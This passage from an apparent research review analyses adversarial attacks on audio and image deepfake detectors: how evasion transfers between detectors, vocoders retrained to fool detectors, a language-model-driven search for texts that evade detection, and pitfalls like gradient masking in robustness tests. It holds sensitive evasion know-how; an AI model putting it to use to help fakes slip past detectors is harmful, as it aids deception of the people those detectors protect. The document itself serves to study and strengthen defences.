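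On the LFCC model, the one-step noise succeeded on every clip from three of the four vocoders but on only 1% of clips from the fourth, StyleMelGAN. This would happen if the noise made the model label nearly every clip as StyleMelGAN. The recurrent model shows nearly the same pattern with a different vocoder, Fullband MelGAN. An average success rate near 75% over the four vocoders may therefore mean that the model gave nearly every clip the same label, which loud noise of any kind might cause.

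The one-step noise was loud, only 3.3 decibels below the speech, or about two-thirds of its amplitude, and the transcriber made more than four times as many errors as before. The two many-step waveform attacks without a size penalty are not comparable in strength either. According to the preprint, they have the same size limits and differ only in their starting point, but one produced noise 27 decibels quieter than the other. The preprint reports no test with untuned noise of the same loudness, so its results don't show how much of the damage came from the tuning.

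Two results hold up better. The Carlini–Wagner noise disrupted all four models while leaving the word error rate almost unchanged. This is evidence of broad transfer across front ends, although for three of the models success only meant that the model named the wrong vocoder. Those three share a definition of success, so their results can be compared fairly. Under the spectral attack the results were 100%, 3.8% and 0%, so testing only one of the three models would have given a wrong idea of at least one of the others. Each model has its own back end as well as its own features, and all the speech imitated a single speaker, so the preprint shows that results depend on the target model but not which part of it is responsible.

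### Detectors that all take the waveform

If the front end decided whether an attack transfers, attacks should transfer reliably between detectors that all work on raw waveforms, and in one recent experiment they did. In *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026) retrained a vocoder with a penalty whenever RawNet2 recognised its output as fake, so that the output needs no further processing to evade detection. The table shows the EER of RawNet2, of AASIST and of TSSD, another end-to-end waveform detector.

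| Vocoder | RawNet2 | TSSD | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Retrained against RawNet2 | 39.1% | 38.3% | 21.1% |
| Retrained against RawNet2 and TSSD | 43.9% | 43.3% | 23.3% |

TSSD's performance dropped almost as much as RawNet2's even when TSSD was not used in the retraining, and AASIST went from under 1% to 21%. Including a second detector in the retraining made little further difference to AASIST. Twenty expert listeners rated the retrained vocoders' speech as more realistic than the original vocoders' speech, so the attack did not rely on degrading the audio.

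The training data may explain much of this. Cui and colleagues trained all three detectors on the same recordings, in which every fake came from the original vocoder. A detector trained this way can do very well by recognising that one vocoder, and may fail on any altered version of it. Retraining the vocoder for the same time without the penalty would have tested this, but they compared only the three vocoders in the table. The experiment is good evidence that these three detectors share a weakness, but weaker evidence that a detector trained on many generators would share it.

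Farooq, Khan and colleagues (2025) also attacked end-to-end networks in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, but their results were much less uniform. They trained a generator, a network that rewrites each fake clip, to fool two detectors called Res-TSSDNet and Inc-TSSDNet. They tested the attack on smaller and larger versions of these detectors and on three other networks. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack for most of the targets.

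| Target | ASVspoof 2019 LA | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| Res-TSSDNet (source) | 98.5% → 26.3% | 95.5% → 0.4% |
| Res-TSSDNet, small | 78.8% → 41.8% | 88.0% → 2.5% |
| Res-TSSDNet, large | 92.1% → 84.2% | 96.3% → 64.1% |
| Inc-TSSDNet (source) | 94.5% → 78.0% | 97.9% → 43.9% |
| RawNet2 | 95.8% → 91.9% | 87.7% → 64.0% |
| ResNet | 99.1% → 85.9% | 98.2% → 62.9% |
| MS-ResNet | 94.7% → 84.5% | 94.8% → 90.5% |

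Under the same attack with the same access, one of the two source detectors lost 72 points of accuracy on ASVspoof 2019 LA and the other lost 17. The larger version of Res-TSSDNet lost only 8 points, fewer than the ResNet, which has a different design. Evidently, changing a network's size can matter more than replacing the network. The dataset also matters, since RawNet2 was the least affected of the last three networks on ASVspoof 2019 LA but lost 24 points on In-the-Wild, where MS-ResNet lost 4.

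The MS-ResNet row may not be a transfer result. Farooq and colleagues list this network as an unseen target in their results, but elsewhere they name it as one of the two detectors used to train the generator. They also tried three source detectors instead of two. At their preferred setting, accuracy after the attack was 49.9% with three and 48.5% with two, so the third source did not strengthen the attack, much as in the vocoder experiment.

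The two studies test nearly the same pair of architectures, since TSSD and the TSSDNets belong to one family. Attacks that Cui and colleagues tuned on RawNet2 raised the EER of TSSD by 35 points, while attacks that Farooq and colleagues tuned on the TSSDNets lowered RawNet2's accuracy on ASVspoof 2019 LA by 4 points. The direction, type of attack and training data all differ, so the figures do not contradict each other. They do show that attacks can transfer almost completely or hardly at all between detectors that both take the raw waveform as input.

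### Keeping the back end the same

It is easier to see what the front end contributes when detectors differ in little else. The detectors in *FoeGlass* (Dehdashtian, Seidman and colleagues, 2026) come fairly close to this. Six of them combine a Vision Transformer, a network originally designed for images, with one of three spectral front ends: the constant-Q transform that underlies CQCC, the mel spectrogram, whose bands follow the spacing of pitch in human hearing, or cepstral coefficients computed from mel bands (MFCC). Each combination exists in two versions, one trained on ASVspoof5, a newer benchmark from the ASVspoof series, and one trained on VoxCelebSpoof.

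FoeGlass uses a language model to write short texts for a speech generator to read. The model receives the detector's score for each recording and uses the scores to write further texts. The resulting fakes are ordinary outputs of the generator, with no added noise or filtering, that fool the detector. The table gives the share of 500 fakes that each detector missed, averaged over five runs of a search that started from a few known examples.

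| Speech generator | Detector trained on | Constant-Q | Mel | MFCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITS | ASVspoof5 | 81.3% | 11.6% | 93.0% |
| VITS | VoxCelebSpoof | 96.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| Kokoro-82M | ASVspoof5 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Kokoro-82M | VoxCelebSpoof | 1.9% | 39.7% | 16.8% |
| xTTS-v2 | ASVspoof5 | 93.8% | 68.1% | 94.0% |
| xTTS-v2 | VoxCelebSpoof | 96.3% | 88.8% | 93.1% |

The front end can matter a great deal. In the first row, the mel detector missed 11.6% and the MFCC detector missed 93.0%. But when the training data was VoxCelebSpoof, the same three front ends were within two points of each other. Over the whole table, changing the front end changed the miss rate by 17 points on average, and changing the training set changed it by 41. Most of that gap comes from Kokoro, without which the averages are 19 and 22 points. The detectors trained on ASVspoof5 missed between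 59% and 100% of Kokoro's speech even before anyone attacked them by searching for difficult texts.

These figures use a fixed threshold of 0.5 and are reported without false alarm rates on genuine speech, so a high miss rate could also come from a detector that accepts nearly everything. Each cell also describes a single trained detector. The repeated runs measure how much the search varies, but not how much results would vary if the detector were retrained. The search varied a lot for the mel detector trained on VoxCelebSpoof (39.7% with a standard deviation of 20.8 points on Kokoro).

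Dehdashtian and colleagues then tested the fakes found against each detector on the others, including two with a different transformer. In almost every case, the transferred fakes fooled the new detector more often than ordinary speech from the same generator did. This is the broadest evidence of transfer across spectral front ends in these studies. But the comparison sets a modest standard, because a detector that rarely misses ordinary generated speech can miss transferred fakes several times as often and still catch most of them.

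Their additional tests on waveform detectors are a reason not to rank architectures by such figures. RawNet2 missed 98.6% of ordinary xTTS speech and 43.4% of ordinary Kokoro speech, while AASIST missed 15.2% and 100%, so which detector seems weaker depends on the generator. The search raised the miss rate wherever it had much room to rise, for example from 15.2% to 42.2% for AASIST on xTTS.

Dehdashtian and colleagues fine-tuned AASIST on fakes found by searching against another waveform detector, RawNetLite. This reduced AASIST's miss rate on new, ordinary speech from the same generator from 15.2% to 0.2%, compared with 5.2% after fine-tuning on ordinary fakes. The defence therefore helped a detector that had played no part in the search. But both detectors take waveforms, and the test used no attacked speech, so the result does not show that the defence would survive a change of front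 end or a new search.

### What carried over from AASIST to SSL-AASIST

AASIST and SSL-AASIST offer another comparison with a nearly constant back end. Gavin Lee audited both in *Watching the Wrong Thing*, published in August 2026 as a project for a short AI safety course. Lee investigated nine questions about each detector's behaviour and internal workings. Three answers were the same for both detectors, one matched only under some conditions, three were opposite, and two questions did not apply to SSL-AASIST.

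| Question | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| Does the detector's confidence help to predict its errors on familiar data? | Yes | Yes |
| Does evidence of a fake remain inside the network after a successful attack? | Yes, on familiar data | Yes, on familiar data |
| Does a single direction in the activations control the verdict? | Yes | Yes |
| Is genuine speech easy to alter so that it seems fake? | Yes | Only on unfamiliar data |
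| Which branch of the back end carries the verdict? | Frequency and time about equally | Mostly time |
| Which part of the final summary contributes most? | Averages and the stack node | Maxima |
| Why does the detector fail on ASVspoof5? | The features lose information | The threshold is in the wrong place |
| Can an attacker evade a monitor without disturbing the part that decides the verdict? | The question applies | The two coincide |
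| Which frequencies carry evidence of a fake? | No single band dominates | The features have no frequency axis |

The two detectors share the part of the network that produces the final summary, but the parts of that summary contribute differently in each. Lee could calculate each contribution exactly because only a linear layer separates the summary from the two outputs. The stack node supplied about 29% of the difference between genuine and fake speech in AASIST, and about 7% in SSL-AASIST. A paper that tested only AASIST could easily have attributed the 29% to the design.

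On ASVspoof5, AASIST misclassified 37.4% of clips at its usual threshold, and SSL-AASIST misclassified 28.7%. Choosing a new threshold on separate data reduced SSL-AASIST's error rate to 4.2%, but AASIST's only to 28.9%. Someone who had studied only SSL-AASIST might recommend the same simple fix for AASIST, where it would remove fewer than a quarter of the errors.

Lee also built monitors that examine a detector's internal activations and flag possibly attacked clips. Their quality depends on the negatives, the harmless clips that a monitor must distinguish from attacked ones. The table gives the AUC, here on a scale from 0 to 1, for the monitor Lee chose to compare on each detector.

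| Negatives | AASIST | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched recordings | 0.987 | 0.823 |
| Recordings with random noise, MP3 compression or resampling | 0.851 | 0.920 |

AASIST has the better monitor when the negatives are untouched recordings, but SSL-AASIST has the better one when they are processed. The processed recordings are closer to what a deployed detector would receive, although Lee points out that all of them began as clean studio speech. A study that reported only the easier comparison, with untouched recordings, would rank the two detectors in the wrong order for most real uses.

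The comparison also depends on the type of attack. SSL-AASIST withstood a one-step white-box attack much better than AASIST did, but a many-step attack still succeeded on roughly 82% to 100% of clips. Lee suspects that the large encoder hides the gradients that the one-step attack needs. If so, a one-step test would make the pretrained front end look more robust than it is.

Lee's single-author project compares two models that differ in more than their front end. Only SSL-AASIST was trained on artificially distorted speech. XLS-R had also been pretrained on a collection from which ASVspoof5 takes its genuine speech, which may explain part of SSL-AASIST's advantage on that dataset. Lee tested no transfer attacks between the two detectors. The audit used one public set of weights for each, and even two training runs of AASIST might have given different answers to some of the nine questions.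 The three opposite answers show that findings can fail to carry over between closely related detectors, but they do not measure how often a new front end is the reason, and Lee does not claim that they do.

### Weighing transfer against dependence

The broadest transfer in these studies comes from attacks that change how the speech is produced, either by retraining the vocoder or by choosing the texts carefully. Such fakes differ from the detectors' training data in many ways. When several detectors miss them, the attack may exploit a weakness common to their architectures, or the detectors may all have been trained on speech from too few generators. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because three front ends failed together on Kokoro without any attack. The Carlini–Wagner noise is a better example of a small change that caused errors across several front ends, but three of its four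 targets did not classify speech as real or fake.

The evidence that results depend on the front end is narrower but mostly cleaner. Wang, Salvi and colleagues kept the training data and procedure constant and found that attacks transferred between spectrogram detectors but hardly at all to RawNet2. The spectral attack in the June preprint ranged in effect from complete detector failure to none, though every model was tested on the same clips with the same definition of success. In the Malafide experiment, SSL-AASIST stayed below 4% under every filter tuned on a sinc-based detector, though its pretraining may explain this as much as its design does.

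These results do not support a ranking of front ends. RawNet2, for example, was the weakest of three detectors under Malafide but nearly immune to noise tuned on spectrogram networks. Different teams trained the RawNet2 copies, and the attacks had little in common. It is also unsafe to extend a result to another detector just because the front ends match, since the Malafide filters transferred well between the two sinc-based detectors in only one direction.

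On this evidence, an attack result from one front end predicts results on others poorly, and testing a second detector with the same front end does not solve this problem. A claim about speech detectors in general needs tests on each kind of front end it covers. There is even less evidence about defences, because almost all of these experiments compare attacks.

It is unclear how much of the variation the front end itself causes, because none of the studies changes only the front end and also repeats the training. An experiment could settle this by attaching several front ends to the same back end, training each combination on the same data with several random seeds, and testing every attack on all the resulting detectors. The results would show whether changing the front end affects the outcome more than changing the random seed does.

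## What must two detectors share for an attack to carry over?

An attack carries over when the change that misleads one detector also pushes another towards the same mistake. In the speech experiments, this happened irregularly, even between detectors with matching front ends. Research on transfer gives a mathematical condition for it, based on how the two detectors respond to small changes. It also suggests two main reasons separately trained detectors would meet that condition: they rely on the same fragile cues, or they inherited a weakness from the same pretrained network.

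### Gradients that point the same way

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the condition from the loss, a number that grows as a detector's output moves away from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss contains one slope for every sample or pixel of the input, which is the rate at which the loss rises when that value increases. A white-box attacker can raise the loss fastest by changing the input along the target's gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker has only the source's gradient to follow. If the change is small and its total size is ε, the target's loss rises by about

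Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓₜ‖ · cos θ,

where ‖∇ℓₜ‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the gradients of the source and the target. The term cos θ is the gradient alignment. At 1, the transfer attack does as much damage as a white-box attack, and at 0 it does none. This version of the formula applies to budgets that limit the square root of the summed squared changes. Other budgets need a slightly different measure of alignment.

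Suppose the input has two numbers, ε is 0.1, the source's gradient is (3, 4) and the target's is (4, 3). Both gradients have length 5, so their cosine is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96. The transfer attack raises the target's loss by 0.48, nearly as much as the 0.50 from a white-box attack. If the target's gradient were (4, −3) instead, the cosine would be 0 and the transfer attack would not raise the target's loss, but a white-box attack would still raise it by 0.50.

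The speech clips in the earlier examples have 64,600 samples instead of two numbers. In that many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 0.004. Gradients that align well enough for an attack to transfer must therefore have some common cause.

The formula also suggests why attacks may transfer better in one direction than the other. The angle between two gradients is the same in both directions, but the increase in loss also depends on the length of the target's gradient. If the second detector's gradient were (8, 6), an attack tuned on the first would raise its loss by 0.96, while an attack in the reverse direction would still add only 0.48. This may partly explain why Malafide filters tuned on AASIST badly damaged RawNet2 but filters tuned on RawNet2 hardly affected AASIST. This is only a suggestion, because the filters are not the small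 added changes that the formula assumes. Gradient lengths are also hard to compare between designs. Doubling all of a detector's scores and its threshold would double the gradient of a loss based on the score without changing any verdict, and Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing lengths across different learning algorithms.

The theory was tested on small classifiers for handwritten digits and Android malware, with the source and target models trained on different examples. The better the source and target gradients aligned, the larger the share of the white-box damage that transferred. Alignment can be computed quickly without running an attack, but only with access to both models.

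Some sources do better than the target itself, which the approximation rules out. For example, one-step noise tuned on AASIST left AASIST unharmed but disrupted models with other front ends. The approximation treats the loss as a smooth slope, but real loss surfaces are uneven, so an attacker's search can stop at a small peak that only the source has. Demontis and colleagues therefore add a third factor, which is how much the source's loss would change if its developer retrained it on a fresh sample of data. In their digit and malware tests, simpler models with smoother losses made better sources.

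### Fragile cues and inherited weaknesses

Attacks also transfer to models that have no gradients, so gradients cannot be the whole explanation. In the digit experiments, small changes tuned on other classifiers fooled random forests, which classify images through a series of yes-or-no tests. One of these tests labelled an image as an 8 if a certain pixel had a value above 0.002, and as a 9 otherwise. The attack raised the pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the answer. That pixel is a fragile cue because, although it separates the two digits well in ordinary images, a tiny change makes it indicate the wrong one.

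According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), such cues are properties of the data, so models trained on separate samples of similar data tend to learn the same ones. In one experiment, different architectures were trained on images with small perturbations generated using one network, and each image was labelled to match its perturbation instead of the visible object. Attacks from that original network transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from these images, as judged by their accuracy on ordinary pictures. In speech, the traces that the generator A07 leaves above 7.6 kHz could be a cue of this kind, because they identify its fakes almost perfectly but occupy a narrow band that a small change might disturb.

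Later work has not settled on one mechanism. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) summarises several studies that attribute failed transfer to mismatched internal geometry or brittle features that differ between models. These explanations overlap, because two networks that use the same cues often have similar gradients.

Models built from the same pretrained network can inherit the cues it uses. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, found that fine-tuned image classifiers inherit fragile features from the pretrained network. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested attacks on 352 classifiers built from 21 public pretrained networks. Attacks computed from the pretrained network alone, without access to the finished classifier or knowledge of its task,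 were on average nearly as effective as white-box attacks. They also beat an attack that could query the target, although that attack was allowed only ten queries per image.

Attacks tuned on one classifier worked almost as well on others built from the same network when training had changed only the added final layers, but they lost much of their strength when training had changed all the weights. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken the shared vulnerability without reliably removing it.

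### Sixty image detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much each shared property matters. They trained 60 image detectors, one for every combination of the following:

- six backbones, the network designs that do most of a detector's work: three are convolutional (EfficientNet-B4, ResNet34 and Xception) and three are Transformers (Swin-T, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S)
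- two kinds of pretraining, on the general photographs of ImageNet or on face recognition
- five training sets, with swapped faces, re-enacted faces, fully synthetic faces, edited faces or all four.

They then took 2,000 fake images made with 36 techniques and altered each one to fool each detector, using two attacks that changed no pixel value by more than 8/255. The first, AutoAttack, is a standard package that combines several attacks. The second, a variant of Carlini–Wagner, looks for changes that still work after the image is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or made noisier. Both succeeded on more than 99.7% of images on average against the detector they were tuned on, so failed attacks could not explain weak transfer. They tested each detector's altered images on the other 59, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs of source and target per attack.

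Simple averages over these pairs would mix the effects of different properties. Two different detectors with the same backbone must differ in pretraining or training data. Of the nine other detectors that share a target's backbone, only four also share its pretraining, compared with 25 of the 50 that have a different backbone. If shared pretraining helps attacks carry over, a simple average will underestimate the effect of a shared backbone.

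Mamede and colleagues therefore compared only pairs that match in every recorded respect except the one being tested. Suppose all the sources were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on swapped faces, and all the targets were pretrained on face recognition and then trained on edited faces. With six backbones on each side, there are 36 pairs, six of which share a backbone. If the attack succeeded on 30% of images for those six pairs and on 10% for the other 30, the difference would be 20 percentage points. Pretraining and training data could not explain this difference, because all 36 pairs have the same combination of both. The published figure for backbones is the average difference across 90 such groups.

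The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the attack success rate, with 95% intervals.

| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner variant |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Only the broad family (convolutional or Transformer) | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

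Sharing any of the properties helps under both attacks, but which one helps most depends on the attack. Under AutoAttack, a shared backbone adds more than twice as much as shared pretraining and about seven times as much as shared training data. Under the Carlini–Wagner variant, shared pretraining and shared training data each add more than a shared backbone, but the intervals for pretraining and training data overlap too much to rank one above the other. The pattern held when the researchers left out any one backbone or training set. They found no evidence that convolutional networks or Transformers, or either kind of pretraining, made consistently better sources.

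Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone makes detectors respond similarly to very local changes, while shared training data makes them learn overlapping cues. An attack whose changes must survive small shifts and rotations might rely more on these shared cues. But they did not measure gradients or internal features, and the two attacks differ in other ways. The Carlini–Wagner variant aims for a margin beyond the threshold, and attacks that fool the source detector with greater confidence are known to transfer better.

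"Shared pretraining" in this study usually means that the source and target were pretrained on the same data and task, not that they started from the same weights. In 750 of the 870 groups behind that row of the table, they have different backbones and so cannot have started from the same weights. Only the other 120 groups did. Most of the effect must therefore come from different networks learning similar things from the same pictures. The two kinds of pretraining also used different learning rates and other settings, which may account for some of the difference.

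De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, found that attacks do not easily transfer between convolutional detectors and detectors based on CLIP, and *RAID* (2025) reports the same divide. CLIP's very different pretraining may explain more of this divide than the CLIP detectors' Transformer architecture does, since belonging to the same broad architecture family added only 3.7 and 7.1 points in the matched comparison.

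### From 7% to 64% on the same detectors

The attacks look weak when averaged over all pairs, with AutoAttack succeeding 7.2% of the time and the Carlini–Wagner variant 19.5%. Mamede and colleagues also calculated the per-input worst case, which counts an image as a success if at least one altered version from a pool of sources fools the target. They used one pool of all the other detectors and a stricter pool that excludes any source that has the target's backbone or whose training set includes all of the target's fakes.

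| Measure, averaged over the 60 targets | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner variant | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all other sources | 7.2% | 19.5% | |
| Worst case, all other sources | 91.9% | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| Worst case, stricter pool | 29.7% | 62.6% | 64.5% |

The 64.5% is an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve by choosing among these images. The stricter pool contains 30 sources for most targets and 40 for those trained on all four kinds of fake. With two attacks, that makes 60 or 80 altered versions of each picture, and the bound counts a success if any of them works. An attacker who can submit a picture only once and cannot see the target's scores cannot know which version to pick. One who can keep submitting versions until one passes could reach the bound, so a real attacker's success rate depends on how many attempts the system allows. A stronger attack within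 the same pixel budget could exceed 64.5%, because the bound covers only the versions the researchers made.

The stricter pool excludes sources that share the target's backbone, but half of its sources still have the target's kind of pretraining. AutoAttack depends mostly on the backbone, while the Carlini–Wagner variant depends heavily on pretraining. That may be why removing similar sources cut the worst case from 91.9% to 29.7% for AutoAttack, but only from 90.0% to 62.6% for the Carlini–Wagner variant. Also excluding sources that share the target's kind of pretraining would show how much vulnerability remains when detectors have little in common.

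Many of the targets were also weak detectors. On a mixture of all four kinds of fake, their average AUC was 75.3%, and the weakest scored 51%, barely better than guessing. A weak detector may catch many fakes only by a narrow margin, so a small perturbation is enough for them to evade it. Stronger detectors might resist more transferred attacks.

Mamede and colleagues trained each of the 60 configurations once. The contrasts average over many detectors, so one lucky run should not distort them much, but results for individual pairs are less reliable. No two detectors differ only in the random seed, so the study cannot show how well an attack carries over to a retrained copy of the same detector, which would be a natural baseline for the other comparisons.

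None of the detectors had any defence against attacks, and defences may change what detectors have in common. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers but more strongly between classifiers trained on attacked examples (adversarial training), even when their architectures differed. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) explains a similar result by arguing that adversarial training teaches different models to rely on the same meaningful parts of an image, so an attack on those parts affects them all.

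All 60 detectors took pixels as input, without first computing a frequency transform or a noise residual, so the study has no equivalent of replacing a waveform front end with LFCC. The tests by Demontis and colleagues have the same limitation, because the attacker in them knows which features the target uses. The 22.3 points for a shared backbone therefore don't measure the effect of a shared speech front end.

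### Speech detectors built on one encoder

Many speech detectors have more in common than most of those image pairs. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 open detectors on 14 datasets. Six of the 12 use wav2vec 2.0 or its multilingual version XLS-R, including the five with the lowest EER on the pooled data. At least four of those five use XLS-R itself, among them SSL-AASIST, whose trained weights are public. All five were also trained on the same fakes, from ASVspoof 2019, as was every other detector in the comparison except one. The five differ mainly in their back ends. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) describes encoders like XLS-R as the standard front end of current detectors and names wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM as the favourites.

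The gradient formula gives a reason to expect transfer between these detectors. If an encoder turns a waveform x into features z, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the waveform as

∇ₓℓ = Jᵀ ∇_zℓ,

where the matrix J describes how each feature responds to each sample. The back end determines ∇_zℓ, but J belongs to the encoder. Two detectors with the same frozen encoder have the same J, so both gradients tend to favour the changes that the encoder amplifies most, even if the back ends have nothing in common. Fine-tuning gives each detector its own J, and the more the encoders drift apart, the weaker this argument becomes.

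Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*, tested frozen encoders on nine speech tasks. They altered recordings using an encoder but no information about the task, and compared the effect with random noise of equal loudness. The table shows results for wav2vec 2.0 and a similar encoder, HuBERT, on two tasks, recognising the intent of a spoken command and transcribing speech.

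| Change to the recording | Intent accuracy, wav2vec 2.0 | Intent accuracy, HuBERT | Word error rate, wav2vec 2.0 | Word error rate, HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise | 93.7% | 99.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Tuned on the other encoder | 88.3% | 98.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Tuned on the same encoder | 55.7% | 69.7% | 19.2% | 26.8% |

Changes tuned on the other encoder did somewhat more damage than random noise, but changes tuned on the encoder in use did by far the most. Because the attack did not use the later stages, a new back end would offer little protection by itself. The samples were small (three draws of 100 recordings), and none of the nine tasks was deepfake detection.

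The best detectors usually fine-tune their encoders, but evidence from speech recognition suggests that fine-tuning is not enough to protect them. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed noise on public speech models and applied it to private versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The noise was at least 27 decibels quieter than the speech, yet it raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The models remained vulnerable even after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

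Detectors might resist transferred attacks better than these recognisers for two reasons. Any wrong word in a long transcript raises a recogniser's error rate, whereas evading a detector requires one particular wrong answer. Fine-tuning for detection also gives the encoder a new task, which may change it more than teaching a recogniser another language.

Direct evidence is scarce. Of the speech studies discussed so far, only Alavi's applied attacks from one XLS-R detector to another. Its detectors all had the same back end, and the targets had learned to resist filters. None of the studies tested an attack tuned on one XLS-R detector against another with a different back end, so it is unknown how much of the encoder's weakness survives fine-tuning for deepfake detection.

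Until someone measures this, it would be unwise to treat detectors with the same encoder as independent tests of an attack. Success against all five leading open detectors could come from a single weakness in XLS-R, and an attack that fails on all five might still work on a detector with another front end. A shared encoder could also help defenders. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) aims to harden an encoder once so that models for many tasks inherit the protection. A hardened XLS-R could protect many speech detectors in the same way, but they would also share any weakness left in it.

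## How should each detector be attacked so that results are comparable?

The same attack program can test one detector less thoroughly than another. White-box attacks follow the gradient of a loss. If a detector's front end or output layer spoils that gradient, the attack fails even though damaging changes exist within the perturbation budget, and the detector looks robust because the search was poor.

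In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found a clear case outside deepfake detection. They trained six classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a paper ballot is filled in or empty. Like a deepfake detector, each chooses between two classes, and none had any defence. They ran the same white-box attack with two losses: cross-entropy, the usual choice, and the difference between the classifier's two outputs. The table shows the accuracy of four of the classifiers on images they had classified correctly before the attack. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole image.

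| Classifier | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SVM) | Cross-entropy | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear (SVM) | Difference | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16 | Difference | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20 | Difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
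| Twins (Transformer) | Cross-entropy | 24.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Twins (Transformer) | Difference | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a budget of 16/255, the cross-entropy attack makes ResNet-20 look like the most robust of the six classifiers. With the other loss, its accuracy is zero at every budget. The choice of loss makes no difference to the linear classifier.

The cause is rounding. Let m be the output for the correct class minus the output for the other class, and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) the resulting probability of the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then

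∇CE = −(1 − p) ∇m.

When the two outputs differ by m = 6, the factor 1 − p in the gradient is about 0.0025, which is small but usable. One ballot image had outputs of 49.2 and −48.6, so m was 97.8 and 1 − p was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. In 32-bit arithmetic, p then rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient becomes exactly 0, so the attack has no direction to follow. Using m itself as the loss removes this factor.

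Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that this failure depends on the scale of the outputs. Dividing all of a classifier's outputs by a constant doesn't change its decisions, but it made an ineffective attack on one image classifier a much more accurate test. Two deepfake detectors could therefore classify every clip identically and still get different robustness scores from the same attack code.

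Researchers call this problem gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that seven of nine defences at one 2018 conference relied on it, and sorted the causes into three groups: gradients that are missing or wrong, that vary at random, and that vanish or explode. Speech front ends could produce all three. A codec or feature extractor that runs as a separate program passes no gradient back to the waveform. Random cropping gives a different gradient on each run. The logarithm in LFCC has a slope of 1/E at band energy E, so a nearly silent band can produce a gradient large enough to outweigh all the others. Evaluators can often work around these obstacles, for example by computing gradients through a smooth approximation of the step that blocks them, or by averaging gradients over many random draws.

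### Signs that an attack is failing

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to gradients do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the change fall short of 100% success.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

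In each case, an attacker with more power does no better than one with less, which should not happen if the search works. ResNet-20 shows two of these signs under cross-entropy: its accuracy rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as the attack budget grows, and stays there when the budget is unlimited. RawNet2 shows similar signs under Malafide, where a transfer attack did more damage than the white-box attack.

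Averages can hide signs that an attack is not working properly, so Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks input by input. Suppose a direct attack succeeds on 60 of 100 clips and a transfer attack on 30. If the direct attack failed on 10 of those 30, at least 70 clips can be attacked successfully. Carlini and colleagues also suggest doubling the number of steps, which should leave the success rate unchanged if the attack has run long enough.

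A detector can show none of the signs and still have its robustness overestimated. In the ballot study, the Twins classifier's accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew, as it should, but at the smallest budget the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 24.3% when 1.1% was possible. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

Later work has added more direct tests of the gradient. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the gradient that the software computes with the slope obtained by nudging the input slightly in a random direction v:

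v · ∇ℓ(x) ≈ [ℓ(x + ηv) − ℓ(x − ηv)] / 2η.

*DRIFT* reports that, for its own image defence, the two sides differed by less than 0.042 in at least 95% of cases. It also reports the length of the gradient (median 1.67), which is essential because if a ballot image had a gradient of exactly zero, the two sides would agree perfectly but the attack would have no gradient to follow.

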